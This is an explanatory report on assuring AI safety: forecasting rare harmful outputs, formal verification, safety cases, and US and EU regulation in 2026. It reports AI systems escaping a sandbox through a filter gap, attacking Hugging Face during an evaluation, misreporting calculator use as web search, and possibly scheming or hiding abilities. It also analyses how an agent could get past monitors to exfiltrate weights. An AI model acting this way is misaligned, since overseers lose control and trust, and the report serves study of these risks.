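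Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each query. A language model's answers to the same query vary, so one safe answer doesn't rule out a harmful one later. They therefore estimate the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether one answer was harmful. These probabilities show how close the model came to failing, even if every answer in testing was safe. They then extrapolate using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes.

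The probability for the riskiest of n queries can be written as 10^(−x). The method assumes that x shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, x falls from 6 to 4 between the two measured rows, which is a factor of 1.5, so it shrinks by 1.5 again in each later row.

| Number of queries | x | Chance that the riskiest query produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
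| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest test queries. They tested their forecasts on queries asking Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

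The method has not been tested on millions of different queries. Jones and colleagues tested it on up to 90,000, and reused queries to simulate as many as 500,000 for one measure of overall risk. They expect it to work for much larger numbers, but checking that would have been too expensive. They also assumed that real queries would resemble the test queries and that users would not adapt to the model's answers.

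Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a more efficient way to measure the small probabilities that such forecasts require. They alter a model's internal processing so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times more likely than it was in the original model. The original model's rate is then 10% ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate a rate this low from 500 answers, and generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. But it requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on fairly small models and single questions.

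OpenAI uses real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between people and an older model and had the new model write the next reply. Models seldom recognise these conversations as tests. Forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator and falsely presenting this as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35, about 21 times the forecast.

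Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation did better where rates changed by at least half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The simulation is much less useful for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

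Extrapolation cannot help much if the test leaves out the kind of prompt that causes the problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a type of prompt so rare that a test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. A forecast based on the other prompts will tend to underestimate the risk. The paper proposes training models so that their risks follow a more predictable pattern, but the test would still lack the rare prompts.

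### Easy questions asked many times

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, but those in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, are not. The paper tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

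If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each of the 16 tries, it would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is higher because the errors cluster. A model that gets a question wrong once often gets it wrong every time, so fewer groups of 16 tries contain any errors.

Clustering makes a test less informative than its size suggests. Each model gave 3,264 answers. If a model got them all right and the answers were independent, the rule of three would put its error rate below about 0.09%. If the answers within each group always agreed, the test would amount to only 136 independent trials, and the bound would be 2.2%. The errors cluster less than that, so the right bound is between the two.

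Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. If a company used a second model to check the first, both could therefore fail on the same question, a common-mode failure like those of the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

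Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and people who tried the original version of each question were right only 91% of the time. So the 86% does not mean that models fail 14% of everyday tasks.

Failures of driverless cars are not always independent either. Millions of miles driven on ordinary days provide little evidence about an event that would confuse a whole fleet at once. *Science of Safe AI* points out that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet whose shared AI makes every car choose the same unsafe action.

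### Updates and deliberate searches

Strictly speaking, a failure-free record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure that the repair caused.

AI companies could collect test hours much faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But if a company updated the model every month, it would have to restart the count after 730 million hours, when the upper bound was still about four failures per billion hours. And if the copies were doing real work, the model would already be deployed, so the public would bear the risk while the company gathered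 evidence.

In practice, some confidence carries over after an update, especially a small one. The amount depends on how often updates introduce serious faults. If one update in 100 does, and developers can't tell which, no amount of earlier testing can justify more than 99% confidence that a new version is free of such faults. Waymo's 270 million miles span several years of changing software, so they measure the company's overall record better than the safety of its latest version. Similarly, a trend that Jones and colleagues fitted to one model would need new measurements for the next.

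The calculations are least useful when someone is looking for a failure. Angell and colleagues give an example in which the model Phi-4 had about five chances in a trillion of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They had another AI model reword the question 25 times, without trying to bypass any safeguards, and one version raised the chance to 1.5 in 1,000.

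By the rule of three, someone whose attempts each succeed with probability p needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is about 600 billion attempts with the original question but only 2,000 with the reworded version. An attacker who looked for the best wording might need even fewer. A low failure rate among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers will succeed.

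An AI system could also do the searching, as OpenAI's long-running model did in its sandbox. The number of trials can then be very misleading. If a system would misbehave only when it saw a real opportunity, n should count only the trials in which it believed it had one. After millions of ordinary tests, n might still be zero, and the rule of three would give no bound.

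## How far does a proof reach outside the computer?

*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, uses a tiny program to show how a proof can catch faults that tests miss. The program compares two integers, x and y. If x is smaller than y, it divides x by y; otherwise it divides y by x. Testing it with x = 4, y = 2 and then x = 8, y = 16 runs every part of it without trouble. But it divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, and when x is −1 and y is 0. Anyone trying to prove that the program never divides by zero would find both cases, because the proof can't be completed while they remain.

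### seL4 and HACMS

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can damage everything else on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler (instructions for a particular processor). Its designers proved that the C code always does what its specification requires. If their assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or freezes, and no attacker can insert code into it. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), the team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and 144 through verification.

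The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues admit that it was "not cheap", but think it cost less than other methods that give less assurance. They made the proof easier by designing the kernel for it. For example, they verified only a single-processor version and kept the kernel from doing several things at once, because that would be much harder to reason about.

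seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where faults could remain:

- The proof takes for granted that the assembler and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware must work as the mathematical model predicts.
- Other devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel.
- The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

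The assumption about hardware is substantial. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports that researchers found around 30 bugs, some of them exploitable, when they verified the design of a different processor. One bug let programs reach memory outside their permitted range. Engineers can therefore replace an assumption about a processor's design with another proof. But the seL4 developers write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", and engineers still have to trust that the factory built the chip correctly and that no cosmic ray will flip a bit.

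*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) presents seL4 as a sign that verification had become practical for useful software. DARPA, the American military research agency, ran the HACMS programme, which applied such methods to a small quadcopter and to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. A "red team" of professional hackers attacked both. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team took over an ordinary quadcopter through a flaw in its camera, replaced its encryption keys and flew it back to their own base, but could not do this to the version with verified software. A magazine report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation adds that the team had six weeks with Little Bird, and more access than real attackers could expect, but failed to disrupt it.

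The proofs covered only key parts of the helicopter's software, and they dealt with security against intruders. They did not show that the helicopter would avoid a power line or that its operators would choose a sensible destination.

### What can tools prove about neural networks?

People wrote seL4 so that they could reason about it, but a neural network's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training. To verify a network, researchers choose a set of inputs and try to prove that each one produces an acceptable output. The most studied property is local robustness, meaning that a small change to an input, such as slightly altering the pixels of a photograph, never changes the network's answer.

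Many tools pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one step computes 2a − b, and both a and b lie between 0 and 1. The result must lie between −1 and 2, and the tool feeds that range into the next step. These ranges always contain the true result, but they are often too wide. For a − a, which is always 0, this method gives a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two copies of a as unrelated. The tool can narrow the range by splitting the inputs into smaller pieces and checking each one. But halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2^d pieces. That is 32 pieces for five inputs, and far too many to check for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. The best tools use tighter bounds and choose carefully what to split, but they face the same exponential growth.

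Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on problems like these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone remains stable within a given region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set rules across ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
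| Vision transformers that label images | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel |
| Power grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | The plan does not break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. People chose the problems to suit the tools or to challenge them, so the percentage is not a success rate for ordinary networks.

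The largest of these networks is still far smaller than a frontier language model. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16, and developers now rarely publish the figure. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than simple classifiers. The competition's two image-labelling transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools could handle them. Even if the tools worked on a network millions of times larger, proving that it was robust would not show that its answers were correct. A network that labels a lorry as a cloud still counts as robust if it gives the same label however the pixels change.

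Rounding is another problem, because proofs often treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them at every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse the code as it actually runs. The tools solved less than a tenth of the problems involving whole networks, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle.

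The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and a tool with a last-minute bug gave 955. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Does the physical world have rules that a proof could use?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argued that these achievements do not carry over to the dangers people most want to prevent. His example was the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal methods to show that its landing software had no internal flaws but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

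Dickson thinks physics, chemistry and biology lack the complete rules that a proof about the world would need. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, want DNA synthesisers to make nothing without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do requires simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took 1.4 petabytes of data.

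Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and safe design rules, which some researchers are now translating into formal languages. He would also design new systems to be verifiable, rather than try to verify existing ones. Another participant objected that nobody could use fundamental physics alone to work out in detail how water freezes. Engineers rely on rules they have measured at a larger scale, and add wide safety margins for what the rules leave out.

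For many machines, such rules are enough. Suppose a car's sensors put its speed at 20 metres per second and are wrong by at most 1. The car starts braking within 0.1 seconds, and its brakes then reduce its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. It will stop within

21 × 0.1 + 21²/(2 × 5) = 46.2 metres

An engineer can use this formula by setting limits that the true values always stay within, without knowing the exact speed or having a theory of how rubber grips the road. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. The car would then need about 223 metres to stop, and the original proof would not apply. The engineer could allow for ice by assuming the weaker braking everywhere, but the car would then have to leave 223 metres clear on dry roads too.

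Dickson's objection is therefore weak when the proof concerns a braking system, but strong when it concerns a virus or a rumour. Small differences in a body or a crowd can grow into large ones, so a model that accounted for this would have to allow for almost any outcome, and the verifier could approve almost nothing. Some of his critics answer that a DNA synthesiser could check something narrower, such as whether an order matches a known pathogen. This needs no simulation of a body, but it would miss a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

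A programmer in the same discussion pointed out a difficulty that arises even without biology. A programmer can prove that a program will behave correctly whatever anyone sends to it, but proving that it will never harm another program is much harder. A series of normal-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, and to rule that out the proof would have to account for every flaw in every system the program could reach. Proving an AI system safe usually requires this harder kind of proof, whereas seL4 and HACMS protect a machine from outside interference.

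Omohundro's answer is to also protect the rest of the world's infrastructure with verified software and hardware that an AI system cannot break into. A participant replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said his eventual solution would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. He considers the period before that infrastructure exists the most dangerous.

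Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. A customer can check a certificate in seconds, but not whether the factory added a hidden circuit or whether an online AI service is running the advertised model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it. This would help after the machine leaves the factory, but inspectors would still have to check how the factory built it.

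### A sympathetic critic

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The competition results support him on this. But the objection applies to proofs about the model itself, not to a gatekeeper, which checks each proposed action without examining the network behind it.

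Hatfield-Dodds's objection to world models is harder to avoid. Someone who proves an AI system safe within a world model still has to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. But the two kinds of work can support each other, since listing how the system might do harm is also a good way to find what a world model has left out.

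He wants people to use AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He would use ordinary software wherever it can do a job as well as a neural network, but he expects networks to remain better at many jobs, so companies will keep using them. He also doesn't think that building only AI tools that answer questions and never act would be stable. A user could turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and automatically carries that action out.

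### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics claim that proofs of AI safety are mathematically impossible. They often cite Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. A later theorem by Henry Rice extends this result to almost any question about what programs do, including whether they ever do something unsafe.

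These theorems rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but they don't prevent a proof about a particular one. Klein and colleagues proved that every request to the seL4 kernel eventually finishes, even though no checker can decide for every program whether it finishes. A practical verifier can also decline to answer. It will then reject some safe programs, which makes it less useful but not less reliable.

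Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a newer argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan treats an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one record, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies. The theorem is that, for any fixed proof system that never proves a falsehood, there is some size beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form

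P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print the x it mentions. The program needs perhaps 10,000 bits for its fixed instructions and about 20 bits to store n. So a program of about 10,020 bits produces x, which contradicts the system's proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can.

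The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity. It concerns proving two claims together, that a case complies and that its complexity K(x) is greater than n, and all the difficulty comes from the second. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the second claim is unprovable for large n even on its own. Suppose the policy is that a car must never choose a speed above 30 kilometres an hour. A verifier can read the chosen speed from the record and compare it with 30, however complicated the camera images in the record are. It can therefore certify every compliant case without proving that any of them is complex. Hasan in fact recommends attaching a proof to each action, much as a gatekeeper does.

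### Cheaper proofs and the remaining work

For a long time, the main practical obstacle was labour, and AI is removing much of it. During 2026, AI systems wrote long machine-checked proofs that settled major open problems in mathematics. They have also become much better at writing verified programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested models on 423 specifications in the proof language Lean, each requiring a program and a proof that it was correct. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with five attempts per task and no chance to reason first or look up known theorems. When it could reason, search a library of theorems and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% with at most ten model calls per task and 95.0% with at most fifty. In the benchmark's original tests, GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the same tasks.

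The tasks are small exercises, such as arithmetic on very large numbers, and Yao wants harder ones drawn from modern software. Larger projects have begun, including an effort to verify the messaging app Signal, which Tegmark mentioned in the 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*. An AI coding assistant has also written a verifier, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second in the neural-network competition, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

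A famous conjecture comes with a specification that mathematicians agreed on long before anyone could prove it, but software seldom does. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items that went in. A human programmer would rarely exploit the omission, but an automated search for any program that passes the checker might find the empty-list program first. Yao's software had to reject answers that left part of the proof unfinished or added a convenient new axiom, but it could not detect when a valid proof was for the wrong requirement. Yao left out several parts of the original benchmark because their specifications came from automatic translation or other unreliable sources.

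Errors of this kind have affected real verified software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor, and its developers proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the code. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah who were testing compilers with random programs found that CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the instruction had room only for numbers down to −32,768. The proof relied on a description of the processor that left out this limit, so it did not rule out the error. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no damage.

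*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert and traces them all to its specification or to parts without proofs. CompCert has also had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. The proof was therefore effective, and people looking for the remaining bugs can focus on the specification and the unproved parts.

### What developers could prove

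The possible targets for a proof fall into three groups, according to what people would have to agree on before they could trust it.

| Target | What a proof can establish | What people must check in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Software components | The code meets its specification for every input | The specification, the hardware and any code without a proof |
| Controllers for physical machines | The machine stays within safe limits if the physical model is right | Whether the model's limits hold in the real world |
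| The general conduct of an AI assistant | Only separate, narrow rules | Almost everything people mean by good conduct |

Developers can already verify many software components, including some that surround an AI model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proves properties of the ordinary software around a language model, but not of the model itself. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry and government ranked formal verification of specific security properties ninth in importance among measures to secure AI. One such property is that a system cannot send out data without authorisation. If someone first specified exactly which connections an internet filter should allow, a proof could also rule out gaps like the one that let OpenAI's research model escape in September 2026.

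A proof about a controller also needs a physical model. In the verification competition, the tools had to prove that the controller would keep the drone stable, but the "drone" was itself a small neural network trained to imitate one flying in two dimensions. Only flight tests could show how closely the imitation matches a real drone in wind. Such tests are much easier to design than tests for every possible failure, because engineers know which assumptions to check.

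There is no agreed specification for how an assistant should behave in general. One of the competition's problems, which gives an idea of what researchers can do so far, uses networks of about 4,000 parameters. One of these networks recognises when a person is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each question in many ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. A tool then tried to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere inside the box. Such a proof would not cover a new wording that falls outside the box, or show that an assistant answers the question honestly after recognising it.

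Developers can move some parts of an assistant's conduct into the other groups by writing them as rules about actions. For example, they could prove that the assistant cannot make a payment without a person's approval. But an assistant that followed this rule could still persuade the person to approve the wrong payment.

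## What must be shown before release, and who checks

Evidence about safety is often inconclusive, and whether a system can be released then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator wants an AI system to fail seriously less than once in 10,000 tasks, and the system has completed 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. The developer cannot release the system yet if it has to show that the system is safe, but it can if the regulator has to show that the system is dangerous.

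Yudkowsky and Soares think developers should have to show that their AI is safe, and that none of them can. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also put the burden of proof on developers, and Tegmark would outlaw AGI without numerical bounds. Supporters of staged release ask only for enough evidence to justify the next step. Wildavsky distrusted any demand for proof in advance.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks developers must make sure their technology is safe, but also that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. A developer could fully accept that responsibility without ever having to prove to anyone outside the company that its technology is safe.

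### Aircraft, reactors and medicines

In the industries people most often compare with AI, the maker has to produce the evidence, and American regulators get involved before the product is finished.

| Product | Before testing or building | Before general use | An accident that shaped the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Certificate for experimental flights | Certificate that the design meets published standards | The Comet crashes of 1953–54 led to stricter fatigue tests |
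| Nuclear reactor | Permission to build | Licence to operate | Three Mile Island in 1979 led to changes in operator training and control rooms |
| Medicine | Application to test it on people, which the regulator has 30 days to block | Approval based on evidence that it is safe and works | A medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in 1937, and Congress required evidence of safety the next year |

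A new medicine goes through a kind of staged release, from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients, but the company needs evidence at each stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this typically takes seven or eight years.

Who checks the evidence also matters. The FAA lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that the FAA had not fully understood repeatedly pushed their noses down. Congress tightened the rules in 2020.

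Amodei wants an agency like the FAA for AI. In June 2026 he proposed that independent testers examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a release. He had earlier favoured laws that only made companies disclose their tests, because he thought rules written before anyone understood the dangers might miss the important risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

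One weakness of the comparison is that regulators of aircraft, reactors and medicines learned what to ask for from accidents that humanity survived, while an AI regulator would need to know what to ask for before the first critical try. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter controls.

### How a safety case works

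A regulator who doesn't yet know what to put on a safety checklist can instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one for each offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

Suppose a company wants its staff to use an AI agent that writes software. The company claims that if the agent tried to copy the model's weights to an outside computer, its chance of success would be below one in 1,000. It argues that the agent would have to get past two safeguards, and that these fail independently.

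| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks unauthorised connections | Testers got past it in 1 of 100 attempts | The filter has a gap the testers missed, like the one OpenAI's model found in September 2026 |
| A monitor alerts staff, who stop the attempt | In drills, staff stopped 490 of 500 attempts | Staff decide that a real alert can wait, as OpenAI's did in June 2026 |
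| The two safeguards fail independently | Engineers found no component that both rely on | One stolen password could switch off both |

On these figures the agent's chance of getting past both safeguards is

1% × 2% = 0.02%

or one in 5,000, which is comfortably within the claim. But if there is a 0.5% chance that the agent could steal such a password, its chance of success is at least one in 200, and the claim fails. The test results would all still be accurate. The case is useful because it shows a critic exactly where to look.

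A safety case also gives the people who write it a reason not to look for dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 versions of one program, has warned that people told to argue for safety tend to collect evidence in favour of it. She wants them to look for ways the system could be dangerous.

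### Safety cases for frontier AI

Most published safety cases for advanced AI sketch how an argument might go. In January 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their colleagues outlined a case for an AI agent working inside the company that built it. A red team would deliberately make the model try to smuggle data out. The developer would have to show that the red team had brought out the model's full ability to do this, that the safeguards would work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that its forecast based on the tests was cautious.

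Two more sketches followed in May 2025. One estimates how much effort people would need to get past a model's safeguards and misuse it. The other relies on training an agent to be honest by having AI systems debate each other. It needs good evidence that an agent that does well in debates is also honest, and that it stays honest once deployed. The sketch describes these as open research problems, so no developer could complete the case yet.

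Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its models could not scheme effectively, because they did badly on tests of their ability to evade oversight and understand their own situation. Arguing that a model cannot do harm is simpler than arguing that it has good motives. But the argument no longer holds once the model gains the missing ability, and it fails if the model can hide that ability from the testers.

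Anthropic has gone furthest with models in actual use. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company or its customers, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all the reasoning. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, when it had not yet discovered the model's break-in of the previous month. The break-in shows that a company can write a careful case while missing relevant evidence in its own records, though it doesn't refute the report, which was about sabotage rather than recklessness.

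An outside reviewer can help only if their tests are reliable. Song and colleagues point out that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple design choices, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same model. Song and colleagues also want secure facilities where auditors can examine a model thoroughly without putting its secrets at risk.

### What the United States requires

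As of late 2026, no federal law requires AI developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The main federal measure is an executive order, signed by President Trump on 2 June, that set up a voluntary framework for government access to advanced models (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, with more emphasis on national security. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. After objections from the industry and from Sacks, the final order reduced this to 30, PPC Land reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

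The framework soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Each description is partly right, because a company may decline to share a model under the framework but cannot ignore an export control.

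This arrangement is unusually unclear about who must prove what. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the threshold that brings a model into the framework is classified. The secrecy may be justified, since a public threshold might reveal what the government fears most. But AI developers have to guess what evidence would satisfy officials, whereas an aircraft maker can read the standards its design has to meet. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

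In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

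The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That describes the failures of July 2026 well. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

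Two drafts in Congress go further. A House draft from June would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but it would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and one safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators want to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects better prospects for legislation after Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

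### Europe, and AI in control rooms

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models that might pose "systemic" risks, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is one of them. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They have to produce evidence but don't need a licence, so they can usually release a model without waiting for approval.

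The Act has separate rules for AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system, but they generally certify their own compliance. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027. Meanwhile, utilities are giving AI more control over their equipment.

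Official guidance for industrial control systems is more specific but not binding. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint principles for operators. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether a job needs AI, and to send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control system. People should stay responsible for safety, the plant should be able to keep running safely if the AI fails, and language models should not make safety decisions. Following this advice would stop many failures from spreading, but the work is left to the utility, which usually cannot inspect the model it is buying.

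### Internal use comes first

Most of these measures concentrate on the moment when a model reaches the public.

| Measure | Before use inside the company | Before public release |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No requirement | Government access for up to 30 days, by agreement |
| White House Accord | Monitoring and audits, but no approval | No approval |
| EU AI Act | Purely internal use is largely exempt | Evaluation and risk reduction for the largest models |
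| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries to the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A published report on the model |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors | Not covered |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and its research model escaped during training. A rule that took effect only at public release would have come too late for both. It could also come too late for a critical try, because the company's own network holds a dangerous model's weights, the computers to run more copies of it and the training process for its successors.

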